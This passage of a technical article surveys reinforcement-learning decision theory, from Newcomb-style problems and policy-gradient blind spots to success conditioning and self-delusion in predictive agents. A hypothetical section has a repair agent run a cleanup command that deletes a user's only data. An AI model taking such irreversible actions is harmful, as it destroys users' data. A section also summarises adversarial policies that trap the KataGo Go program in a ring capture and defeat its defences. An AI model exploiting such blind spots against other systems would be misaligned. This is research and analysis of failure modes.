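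In a simulated grid, Basu and colleagues' method reached an average return of about 18, while one method that aims for stability stayed near 0 and another made no notable progress. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result suggests, because it only bounds the shortfall to the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the order of the largest possible return. Computing the method's extra terms also requires a model of how the environment reacts.

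Chen and Huang (2025) avoid this requirement in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* by deploying slightly different policies and comparing their returns. In Newcomb's problem, $p = 0.6$ earns 8 and $p = 0.4$ earns 7, which gives the correct slope of 5. They prove that their method approaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time if a regulariser outweighs the environment's sensitivity and the agent visits every state often enough. However, the environment has to respond afresh to each trial policy, which could be slow if the response comes from people who learn about an agent over months.

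An agent can also choose among whole policies when it acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this by scoring each candidate policy by its worst-case expected return. In a version of Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 1 and 10, the agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55, which is optimal. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether it could learn to choose this way.

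The way Aryal and colleagues' agent updates also bears on Parfit's problem. When an observation rules out a course of events, the agent keeps the value of that course in its calculation, so that its later evaluations agree with its original ones. A traveller who reasoned like this in town would still count the episodes in which the driver leaves non-payers in the desert. Aryal and colleagues have so far implemented the method only for single-step problems.

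### Whether the costly act is rational

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should take one box or pay the driver after the prediction has been made. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% taking one.

The case for two-boxing is that the contents are already settled, so taking both boxes gives \$1,000 more whatever is in the opaque one, and that an act shouldn't change one's beliefs about things it can't affect. One-boxers do leave richer, but on this view the predictor rewarded them for being a certain kind of agent, and no act available after the prediction would have given a two-boxer the million. A causal theorist can agree that one-boxing is the best policy, and would pay to become a one-boxer before the prediction, but denies that this makes one-boxing the right act afterwards.

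Defenders of the best policy reply that a standard of rationality should not leave its followers predictably worse off. The causal agent pays \$300,000 for a contract to stop itself from doing what it considers rational, while an agent that keeps to the best policy gets the same prediction for free. The reply is more persuasive in Newcomb's problem, where the agent learns nothing between forming the plan and carrying it out. In Parfit's problem, the traveller knows that the lift has happened, so they will pay only if they stick to an earlier plan or are willing to evaluate policies from a time before the lift.

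Much of the disagreement is about what to evaluate. Russell and Subramanian judge programs instead of actions because designers control the program, and that reason applies here too. A developer chooses the weights before any driver makes a prediction, and so has good reason to prefer weights that make the agent pay. Anyone predicting what an agent trained by ordinary methods will do should expect it to refuse, because those methods hold the driver's response fixed.

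The developer's choice also depends on how well the driver predicts the agent's behavior. If the driver is right with probability $q$, always paying earns $900q$ and never paying earns $1000(1-q)$, so paying is better only if $q$ exceeds about 0.53. An agent trained to pay drivers who can't tell how it will behave would lose money without improving its chance of a ride.

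## Rarely visited situations and tests of single decisions

A traveller in Parfit's problem who refuses to pay in town soon stops getting lifts, and so no longer faces that decision. Training then has no more episodes that could make the traveller more or less likely to pay. The policy gradient weights each decision by how often the policy reaches it, $d^\pi(h)$, so a rare situation has little influence on the parameters and an unvisited one has none.

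### A costly mistake with little weight

Suppose one repair task in 10,000 puts the agent in a folder that holds the user's only copy of some data. The agent can run a cleanup command that deletes the data, for a return of $-100$, or ask first, for a return of 1. This decision's weight in the gradient is its frequency times the difference between the two returns, $0.0001 \times 101 \approx 0.01$. A choice that arises in half of all episodes and changes their pass rate by two percentage points has about the same weight. If deleting the data counts only as a failed task, with a return of 0, the weight falls to 0.0001.

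A training run on 5,000 tasks has about a 61% chance of including no such folder. Even if a task does have one, GRPO removes the effect of the large penalty for deleting the data. When five of ten attempts delete it, those five get an advantage of $-1$ and the others $+1$, whether the penalty is 1 or 100, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scale. And if the agent deletes the data 99% of the time, about nine groups in ten contain only deletions. All ten returns are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

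DeWeese and Qu construct a problem, similar to Bhandari and Russo's row of states, in which the decisive points have no weight. An agent starts on the fourth of seven squares in a row and can step left, step right or stay. Each time step spent on square 1 gives a reward of 1, each on squares 5 and 6 gives -3, and each on square 7 gives 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, always going left gives a discounted return of 7.29 and always going right gives 140.67.

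An agent that always goes left visits only squares 1 to 4, and changing any single action there would not improve its return. One step right from the start lowers the return to about 3.2, because the agent then turns back immediately. Its serious errors are on squares 6 and 7, where it would also go left. On square 7, staying for one extra step would gain about 18, but the gradient multiplies that gain by zero because the agent never visits that square.

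### Exploration and random starts

A developer can make the agent try actions that it would otherwise avoid. In the A/B problem where the second step sees the first, take an agent that always chooses A after A. Let it choose B at the start with probability $p$, and B after B with probability $q$. Its average return is

$$J = 1 - p + 2pq,$$

so the gradient is $2q - 1$ for $p$ and $2p$ for $q$. If training starts at $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0$, small gradient steps bring $p$ to zero by the time $q$ has reached about 0.0001. The agent stops visiting the point after B before it has learned what to do there.

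If the developer instead keeps $p$ from falling below 0.01, $q$ continues to rise. Once $q$ passes one half, B becomes the better first choice and $p$ rises too. But learning at the second step is a hundred times slower than if every episode reached it. The delay compounds when reaching a situation takes several unusual actions, as in Kakade and Langford's row of 50 states.

Exploratory starts, which Bhandari and Russo's theorem requires, give weight directly to the neglected points. In the row of squares, the agent would learn to stay on square 7, which makes crossing squares 5 and 6 worthwhile. Random starts can still fail when the agent can't set its decision rules separately. In DeWeese and Qu's number-matching problem, two agents can't see each other's numbers, and 21% of episodes start with both on 1, the better number. Agents that always choose 0 soon leave that state, and spend about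 90% of their discounted time with both on 0 and 2% with both on 1. Choosing 1 together for one step loses 12 when both are on 0 and gains 8 when both are on 1. Because they spend far more time on 0, ordinary gradient training keeps them there.

Testers also have to know which situations to start from. For a language-model agent, each situation needs a history the agent could plausibly have produced and a computer whose state matches that history.

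### The trembling hand

Game theorists add errors to their models to rule out bad plans for situations that never arise. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed assuming that every player has a "trembling hand" and so picks each available action with at least some tiny probability. Theorists find strategies that are best responses despite these slips, then let the probability of a slip shrink to zero.

If an agent in the visible A/B problem intends to choose B first but slips and chooses A in 1% of episodes, "B, then copy" earns about 0.01 more than "B, then always B". It still earns more at any smaller nonzero slip probability. The trembling-hand test therefore rules out "B, then always B", whose bad rule for what to do after A goes unused when there are no slips.

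It does not rule out "A, A" in the blind problem. If the agent slips to B at the other step 1% of the time, choosing A earns 0.99 and choosing B earns 0.02. Slips make the agent visit more situations, but they don't make two decisions change together.

Selten's argument also lets the slip probability approach zero, which isn't practical in training. Any positive probability is enough to reveal a bad rule in theory, but an agent that rarely slips learns slowly from its slips. The probability therefore has to be large enough to affect learning, and at that size it can change which policy is best. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 and a detour earns 9, but a slip on the shortcut earns $-200$. An agent that slips 1% of the time averages 7.9 on the shortcut, so it should learn to take the detour. If the developer turns off the random actions after training, the detour becomes the worse choice because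 the shortcut then always earns 10.

### Changing one action and running the rest

One can also test a trained agent's decisions directly. The tester restores the environment to the moment before a decision, makes the agent take a different action, and lets it follow its own policy to the end. After repeating this $n$ times with the new action $a'$ and $n$ times with the agent's usual behaviour, the tester compares the average rewards from that point on:

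$$\hat A(h,a') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i(h,a') - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i(h,\pi).$$

This is an estimate of the advantage. A clearly positive value shows that the policy is not sequentially optimal.

The number of runs needed to detect a mistake depends on its size. When pass rates are 40% and 60%, about 50 runs of each action make the gap twice its standard error. A gap of five points around a pass rate of 50% requires 800 runs of each. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports an average cost of \$2.88 for ten attempts at a software task with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At that price, 1,600 full attempts would cost about \$460, and testing one alternative at each of 50 steps would cost about \$23,000. Runs from the middle of an episode are shorter, so the actual cost would be lower. A tester who runs a hundred such comparisons should expect a few gaps to exceed two standard errors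 by chance.

Hidden information can make a sound decision look like a mistake. If a fault is in file X 60% of the time and in file Y 40% of the time, an agent that doesn't yet know which should open X first. But if a tester restarts a recorded episode in which the fault is in Y, opening Y will look better. A fair test has to average over all the environments that fit what the agent has seen, not just the one in the saved copy.

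The test also misses changes that help only in combination. In the row of squares, an agent that usually goes left loses by taking one step right from the start, and loses more by taking two. It gains about 2.3 by taking three, even though it turns back afterwards. Testing single actions at squares 1 to 4 would reveal nothing wrong. Because the agent sees its square, the one-step deviation principle guarantees that testing single actions at every square would reveal an error. Here it would reveal errors at squares 6 and 7, if the tester restarted the agent there. In the blind problem, the test finds no error anywhere for "A, A".

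### Environments that can't go back

Unlike chess programs, which can return to any earlier position, software agents often can't restore the computer to an earlier state. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, call an environment non-serializable if its state can't be saved at an arbitrary step and loaded later. Their main example is the Docker container, an isolated software environment in which many coding agents work. A tool can save running containers, but it can lose shared memory and break the links between background processes.

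The other option is to start a fresh container and repeat all the earlier commands. Repeating long compilations and test runs takes a lot of computing time, and the result may differ, because commands can depend on the clock, on how the computer schedules its processes, or on outside systems.

Ding and Zhang found a faster way to restore the environment at a given step for many tasks. Software agents mostly change their environment by editing, creating and deleting files in the repository, so the system stores those changes at each step and applies them to a clean copy, which takes seconds. If the agent has changed anything else, for example by installing a package, the system reruns the original commands.

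They used this to search for better solutions. The agent attempts each task ten times. Each attempt after the first is equally likely to start over or to branch from the middle of an earlier attempt, where the agent replaces the old step with a new one and continues. On SWE-bench Verified, branching raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 75.4% to 75.6% and cut the cost from \$2.88 to \$2.38. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 58.0% to 60.2%. The largest gain was on a set of tasks in several programming languages, where the open model Devstral Small 2 went from 31% to 38%.

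This experiment shows that restarts are practical in software work, but it doesn't measure the quality of single decisions, because the system never runs many continuations of two actions from one point. It branches from points where the agent had read an unusual set of files or had reasoned at length, and discards earlier attempts that broke existing tests. On a 50-task sample, the system solved 60% of tasks with these branching points and 56% with random ones, a difference of two tasks. When a language model judged which steps were worth revisiting, the system solved 54% at more than twice the cost.

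### Choosing among the agent's own actions

Testing every decision separately takes many runs, but one can test many decisions together. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, a critic network estimates how well each would turn out, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. This method, *one-step lookahead*, needs no restarts because the agent carries out only the chosen action.

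If the original policy were sequentially optimal at the points it visits, every action it might propose would have an advantage of zero. By the performance difference lemma, choosing among its proposals would then leave the average return unchanged, no matter how good the critic is. A higher return therefore shows that some of the agent's individual decisions were mistakes. The original agent can reach the points where these mistakes occur, because lookahead chooses only among actions the agent might propose.

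Zainullina and colleagues tried this with two agents on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They trained the critic on 80,000 successful and unsuccessful attempts by successive versions of an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B. With four proposals per step, that agent's success rate rose from 22.8% to 32.4%, averaged over ten runs with a standard error of about one percentage point. The success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 22.0% to 29.2%, although the critic had not been trained on that agent's attempts.

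The Qwen agent's gain of 9.6 points is an average advantage of 0.3 points per step over a 32-step attempt. A single restart test would be unlikely to detect an error that small, though the errors may be concentrated in a few steps. When the researchers gave later rewards more weight in the critic, attempts became longer and the agent was less likely to skip reproducing the fault or running tests. Those steps bring no immediate reward, so a critic that gives later rewards too little weight undervalues them.

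Lookahead can also mislead. The gains levelled off beyond eight proposals. The critic's estimates also rose for attempts that went on to fail, because picking the highest of several estimates favours actions that the critic overrates. The measured gain is therefore probably smaller than a perfect critic would achieve with the same proposals. Because the critic was a separate network, the experiment doesn't show that the agent's own weights could have produced the better choices without making other choices worse.

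Newer agents now do much better than these. Lookahead combined with choosing the best of 15 attempts reached 40.8% on the full benchmark in 2025, a record at the time for open models. In February 2026, *SWE-Master* reached 61.4% with a smaller open model in single attempts and 70.8% with extra computation at test time. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 76.2% of tasks. That last figure is weaker evidence of mistakes than it seems, because an agent with two equally promising fixes and no way to tell which one works will succeed half the time, and at least once in eight attempts more than 99% of the time, without making any bad decisions.

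### Go programs away from familiar positions

Board games have the longest record of search improving on a network's own choices. KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses a network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning, then explores possible continuations. Each "visit" adds one position to its search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the network without search plays like one of Europe's top 100 players, and that the program with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than any human.

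KataGo's training already uses this difference. The program plays against itself, and its network learns to copy the moves its search selects. After more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, search still improved on the network's first choice, which means many of the network's moves were not the best available. But search considers long sequences of moves by both players, so this improvement doesn't measure how much changing one move would help.

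Self-play covers the positions that two copies of KataGo reach, but an opponent that plays differently can lead KataGo to others. Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The opponent won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

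The opponent plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often until the move before. Searching further helps only partly, because the search evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network. One-step lookahead has the same weakness, since it can be no better than the values it assigns to unfamiliar situations.

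From December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from chosen positions where the trap was already under way. A later network, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 games against the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it used a variation of the trap to win 47% of games against that network playing at 4,096 visits per move.

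Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. By then the developers had increased the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent and added examples of newer attacks. New opponents still won:

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
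| Nine rounds of training against updated opponents | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the second defence, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent. With a little search, the final version usually beat all the earlier opponents. But the last opponent used only 26% as much computation as the defence. Another, trained without access to the program's intermediate versions, used less than 5% as much and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had made attacks harder.

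The first attack fits the idea that training leaves unvisited decisions unconstrained. The defences fit it less well, because the defended networks had trained on many ring positions and still misjudged new ones that human players find no harder. Training on examples of a situation isn't enough if the network doesn't generalise to new variations. Since the weakness survived the change of network design, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play itself, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does.

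### After the agent's own mistakes

An agent's own actions can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. Studying its decisions there requires a standard for what it should do after an error, which a recording of a good episode doesn't provide. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) used games in which a program can compute a recommended action in every state the agent reaches, including those that follow mistakes. Jev is a commercial model that writes no text and only picks from a list of options. At each step of a game, the researchers gave it the situation and the legal actions, then carried out its most probable choice.

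The clearest decline came in BabyAI-Text, where the agent moves around a grid to carry out instructions such as "go to a grey ball". Jev chose the recommended action 52% of the time on the first step but 7% of the time from the seventh step on, below the 17% expected from random choice. It completed 21% of 250 missions. After the first step, 96% of its moves forward ran into an object or a wall and changed nothing, and it usually tried the same move again.

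The figure of 7% overstates how many separate mistakes Jev made. Each request contained only the last three observations and the two actions between them. After a few failed moves, the next request was identical to the one before, so Jev, which always took its top choice, had to repeat the same move until time ran out. Only 2,497 of the 21,764 steps needed a new request. Like an absent-minded driver, Jev returned to the same decision point dozens of times, and one bad decision rule counted as an error on every visit. Successful missions also ended early, so most of the later steps came from failing ones.

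Limited memory doesn't explain all of Jev's repeated actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, each request included the full history, yet 45% of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two, and in 21 of 134 games it took the same action with the same result at least ten times in a row. Adding instructions to the BabyAI-Text requests, including advice against repeating an action that changes nothing, raised the success rate from 21% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that the researchers tested without letting it reason first, got stuck in similar loops in BabyAI-Text but completed 54.5% of the ALFWorld games, compared with Jev's 35.1%.

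In Blackjack, where hands are short and the cards on the table show everything the player needs to know, Jev made the optimal choice 90% of the time and lost only 0.01 in expected return per decision. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, the researchers also asked for one move at each of 500 fixed positions, so that earlier errors couldn't affect the answer. Jev chose an optimal move 32% of the time, and its choices lowered the chance of reaching the goal by an average of 9.1 percentage points. When each option listed the squares where the agent might land, Jev chose an optimal move 62% of the time and the average loss fell to 2 points. So some of the failures in these games come from difficulty in working out the consequences of a move, and would occur even if every earlier move had been optimal.

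All these scores measure an action against what an expert or an optimal player would do, which isn't quite the test for sequential optimality. The best move for an agent that will soon slip into a hole anyway may differ from the best move for one that will play perfectly. Jev also was not trained on the games' returns, and the researchers hypothesize that it learned from single decisions. The study is therefore better evidence about using such a model step by step than about agents trained end to end.

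To isolate the effect of past errors, a researcher could run the agent from the same environment state with two different histories, one full of failed attempts and one that reaches that state without errors. If both histories contained the information needed to finish the task, a lower success rate with the error-filled history would show that the record of its own mistakes makes the agent decide worse.

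## Agents trained to predict actions

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors in a model's history affect its later answers. The model had a list of words, each with a number. At every turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, so an old error didn't make the new step any harder. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors made them worse too.

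The researchers suspect that this comes from training on prediction. A text full of mistakes usually continues with more mistakes, so a good model predicts them. If the prediction is also the agent's next action, the agent makes the mistakes it predicts. Agents built from predictors can also decide badly for other reasons, even when every prediction is correct.

### From a prediction to a policy

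To build such an agent, a developer trains a model on recorded episodes and their outcomes. The developer then *conditions* the model on success by telling it that the current episode will succeed, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. The Decision Transformer of 2021 works this way, with a target return in place of success. Imitating only successful attempts leads to much the same policy. Golubev and colleagues trained their repair agent this way before starting reinforcement learning.

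Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the data. If episodes end in success or failure, $Q$ is a probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives the conditioned policy

$$\pi_1(a \mid h) = \pi_0(a \mid h)\,\frac{Q^{\pi_0}(h,a)}{V^{\pi_0}(h)}.$$

The conditioned agent takes an action more often than it appears in the data if that action succeeded more often than average. But $Q^{\pi_0}$ measures how well the action turned out when $\pi_0$ made the later decisions. Sequential optimality requires $Q^{\pi_1}$, because the conditioned agent, $\pi_1$, will make those decisions.

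### The mountain race

*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) illustrates the difference with a runner who chooses between a ridge path and a forest path, each of which forks. On the ridge, one branch always leads to success and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, either branch succeeds with probability 3/4. The runners in the data made every choice at random.

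In the data, half of the ridge runs succeeded and three quarters of the forest runs did. The conditioned agent therefore takes the ridge with probability $0.5/(0.5+0.75) = 0.4$. Once there, it always picks the right branch, because every successful ridge run did. Its overall success rate is

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.85.$$

That is better than the random runners' 62.5%, but an agent that always took the ridge and then the right branch would succeed every time. If the agent takes the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, it does worse, because it always runs through the forest and succeeds 75% of the time.

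The agent chooses the ridge too rarely because it values the ridge at 1/2, the success rate of runners who pick a branch at random. The ridge is worth 1 to this agent. A larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model already predicts the random runners perfectly.

The error grows with the number of later decisions that have to be right. If the ridge had ten forks instead of one, a random runner would get through once in 1,024 attempts. The conditioned agent would take the ridge about 0.13% of the time, even though it would choose correctly at all ten forks.

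### Measuring incoherence

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, named this problem *predictor-policy incoherence*. Karwowski and Douglas later refined the measure. They compare a policy $\pi$ with a second policy that chooses actions according to how often $\pi$ itself would go on to succeed:

$$\pi^\delta(a \mid h) \propto Q^\pi(h,a)^{1/\delta}.$$

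The number $\delta > 0$ sets how strongly this second policy favours better actions. As $\delta$ approaches zero, it takes only the best ones. The *incoherence* of $\pi$ is

$$\kappa_\delta(\pi) = \sum_h d^\pi(h)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi^\delta(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are the same. A policy with zero incoherence is *coherent*.

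For the conditioned runner, the ridge is worth 1 and the forest 0.75. With $\delta = 1$, the comparison policy takes the ridge with probability $1/1.75 = 4/7$, while the runner takes it with probability 0.4, so the incoherence is about 0.059.

A runner who took the ridge with probability 4/7 and always chose the right branch would be coherent for $\delta = 1$, but would succeed only 89% of the time, because the standard itself leaves some probability on the worse path. Lowering $\delta$ reduces this loss, but a coherent policy can still be poor. For example, suppose a runner always takes the forest, picks either branch there with equal probability, and would run into the chasm if placed on the ridge. Given that habit, the ridge is worth nothing, so the runner is right to avoid it. The fork on the ridge has no weight in the measure because the runner never gets there. This policy, which has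 the same fault as "A, then always A", has zero incoherence for every $\delta$ but succeeds 75% of the time.

### Retraining on the agent's own episodes

A developer can reduce incoherence by running the conditioned agent, recording its episodes, training the model on them and conditioning on success again. Each round then values actions by how well the previous round's agent finished, instead of how well the original runners did:

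$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid h) \propto \pi_k(a \mid h)\,Q^{\pi_k}(h,a).$$

In the mountain race, the agent learns to choose the right branch on the ridge in the first round, and learns to go there in later rounds.

| Rounds | Probability of taking the ridge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random runners) | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 85.0% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 86.8% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 97.5% |

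Karwowski and Douglas prove that the probability of success never falls from one round of retraining to the next. If the original data give every action some probability in every state, the policies converge to an optimal one. Otherwise they may not, because if no runner in the data ever took the ridge, for example, retraining would never make the agent try it.

Incoherence also tends to zero, provided that $\delta$ shrinks as training goes on. With $\delta = 1/k$ after $k$ rounds, incoherence falls from 0.059 after the first round to 0.018 after the tenth. With $\delta$ fixed at 1, incoherence would eventually rise, because the agent would come to favour the ridge more strongly than that standard requires.

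Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculates how much one round achieves. At any decision point, the new policy's average advantage over the old one satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_{k+1}(a \mid h)\,A^{\pi_k}(h,a)}{V^{\pi_k}(h)} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q^{\pi_k}(h,\cdot)}{\text{mean of } Q^{\pi_k}(h,\cdot)}\right)^2,$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the old policy's actions. For the random runners, the right-hand side is 1 at the fork on the ridge, so one round doubles the success rate there. At the start it is only 0.04. Progress is very slow when the actions are nearly equal. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round raises the average from 50% to 50.005%. At that pace, an agent needs 230 rounds before it picks the better option 99% of the time.

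Karwowski and Douglas show that when actions fully determine the agent's route, $k$ rounds of retraining give the same policy as conditioning the original data on $k$ successes in a row along the same route. They use this equivalence to derive a rate of improvement. The equivalence fails in random environments, because an action that sometimes leads to an unusually easy route would get credit for that luck in all $k$ successes. The guarantee that retraining doesn't lower the success rate still holds in these environments, but it assumes a model that fits its data exactly.

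Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and then retrained it twice on its own games. Its average score when moving first, counting a draw as half a win, rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. They measured incoherence as the gap between the network's predictions with and without the information that it would win. This gap fell after the first round of retraining and rose after the second. The experiment supports the prediction about performance better than the one about coherence.

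### Mistaking luck for skill

Conditioning on a high return causes a separate problem when chance affects the result. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The data contain both choices equally often. Every episode with a return of 10 comes from the gamble, so an agent conditioned on 10 always gambles and averages 2, less than the 3.5 averaged by the policy that produced the data.

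Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove when this kind of conditioning works. An agent can reliably reach a target only if the target gives no information about the environment's random outcomes beyond what the history and actions already give. A return of 10 fails this test because it implies that the gamble paid off, and the agent can copy the decision to gamble but can't make the gamble pay off.

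Their remedy is to group episodes by what the agent did, so that a group's label doesn't reveal anything about luck, and to condition the agent on the group's average return. In the board game Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random, this raised the best average return from 0.80 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.

Russo reconciles this with the result that conditioning on success never does harm, which also holds in random environments, by distinguishing the success criterion from the developer's real objective. If the objective is the probability of success, lucky successes in the data do no harm, because an action gets more weight only if it succeeds more often than average. Harm arises when the developer wants a high average return but defines success as reaching a threshold. In the gambling example, one could instead label each episode a success with probability equal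 to its return divided by 10. The sure reward then succeeds half the time and the gamble a fifth of the time, so the conditioned agent takes the sure reward with probability 5/7 and gets an average return of 4.1.

A high threshold sometimes helps. In Russo's example with 100 options, a moderately high threshold improves the average return more than faithful labels do, because it separates the one good option more sharply from the mediocre ones. Raising the threshold further favours options that are merely volatile.

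A repair agent's objective is to pass the tests, so imitating the passing attempts is safe in this respect. Imitating only the shortest passing attempts might not be safe, because many of them could be lucky guesses submitted without running the tests.

Repeated retraining doesn't necessarily fix the problem in agents that take a target as an input. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that treat each episode as an example of how to reach the result it had. Retraining leads these agents to optimal behaviour when the environment is deterministic, and close to it when there is very little randomness. With more randomness, a tiny change in the environment can cause a sudden jump in how often the agent reaches its goal.

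### Treating one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent's error about the world rather than about its own later decisions. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on the expert's choices but isn't told where the prize is. It correctly learns that the expert is equally likely to open either box and always finds the prize.

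If an agent now picks a box by sampling from the model, the model still predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, but the agent finds it only half the time. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because it depended on that location. The model treats the agent's choice as the same kind of evidence, even though that choice doesn't depend on where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

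Their solution is to treat the agent's own actions as *interventions*, a term from the theory of causality for setting a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. The two ways of updating beliefs are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

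$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$. The agent can still learn about $\theta$ from what happens after its action, but not from the action itself.

A repeated version shows how strong the delusion can be. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the agent plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But a model that treats the choice as an expert's also multiplies those odds by six. Playing machine 3 and losing therefore doubles the odds, and the model's probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 1/5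 to 1/3.

Ortega and colleagues ran this agent three times for 20 rounds each. In two of the runs it settled on a wrong machine, and in one of those it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. The agent that treated its actions as interventions explored more and came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

To train a model to make this distinction, one can let it act and then have an expert who knows $\theta$ show what they would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's action while its own action stays in the history. Recordings alone aren't enough, because they don't contain the expert's response to actions the expert never took. The problem is also small when observations soon reveal $\theta$, since the agent's own actions then add little to what the model can infer.

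Douglas and colleagues give an example in which a language model is asked who wrote a paper. If it lacks the answer, it may guess "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model then predicts text as if Maxwell were the likely author and repeats the claim.

They also tested a remedy that needs no expert. A small network learned to open a 15-switch padlock from the games of players who knew the code, but the last five digits of the code changed every game. The network predicted success too confidently once it had set those switches. Fine-tuning on its own games, including the failures, cut the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so correcting the false belief did not by itself improve how the network searched for the code.

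### What reinforcement learning changes in language models

Reinforcement learning on an agent's own episodes is closely related to retraining. Let $\ell$ be the loss for imitating the successful episodes of the current policy, and let rewards be 0 or 1. Russo shows that, before the policy has moved,

$$-\nabla \ell = \frac{1}{J(\pi)}\,\nabla J(\pi).$$

A single small step of imitating successes therefore changes the policy in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. The methods diverge when the developer keeps training on the same batch, because later imitation steps still credit actions by how the old policy finished the episode, while REINFORCE collects new episodes with the current policy. Golubev and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, so they were also correcting for incoherence, although it's impossible to tell from their scores how much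 of the gain came from that.

This correction can fail if the agent starts out weak. A random runner trained with REINFORCE first learns to avoid the ridge, and begins to favour it only once it picks the right branch there more than three quarters of the time. With ten forks, it might abandon the ridge long before that. Karwowski and Douglas cite experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues that fit this account. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed where the best action for a random policy was also best for an optimal one, and to fail elsewhere. A language model has an advantage because it has already learned a lot from text. If it picked the right branch 90% of the time from the start, training would favour the ridge immediately.

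For many tasks, though, developers have no reliable reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, observed that most language agents still learned from expert demonstrations. They let an agent try its own alternatives to the expert's actions and trained it either to predict what happened next or to explain why the expert's choice was better. Both methods outperformed pure imitation across eight environments. This data should reduce self-delusion because it shows what happens when the agent acts without the expert's knowledge. It helps less with incoherence because the agent sees only the immediate result of an alternative action, not how well it would have finished the task from there.

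Reinforcement learning may also explain an exception that Sinha and colleagues found. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, were no less accurate after a history full of errors. This training may have taught them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. But they also worked out each turn afresh, without referring to their earlier answers. Ignoring the history could also explain the result, since removing it helped models without thinking mode, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

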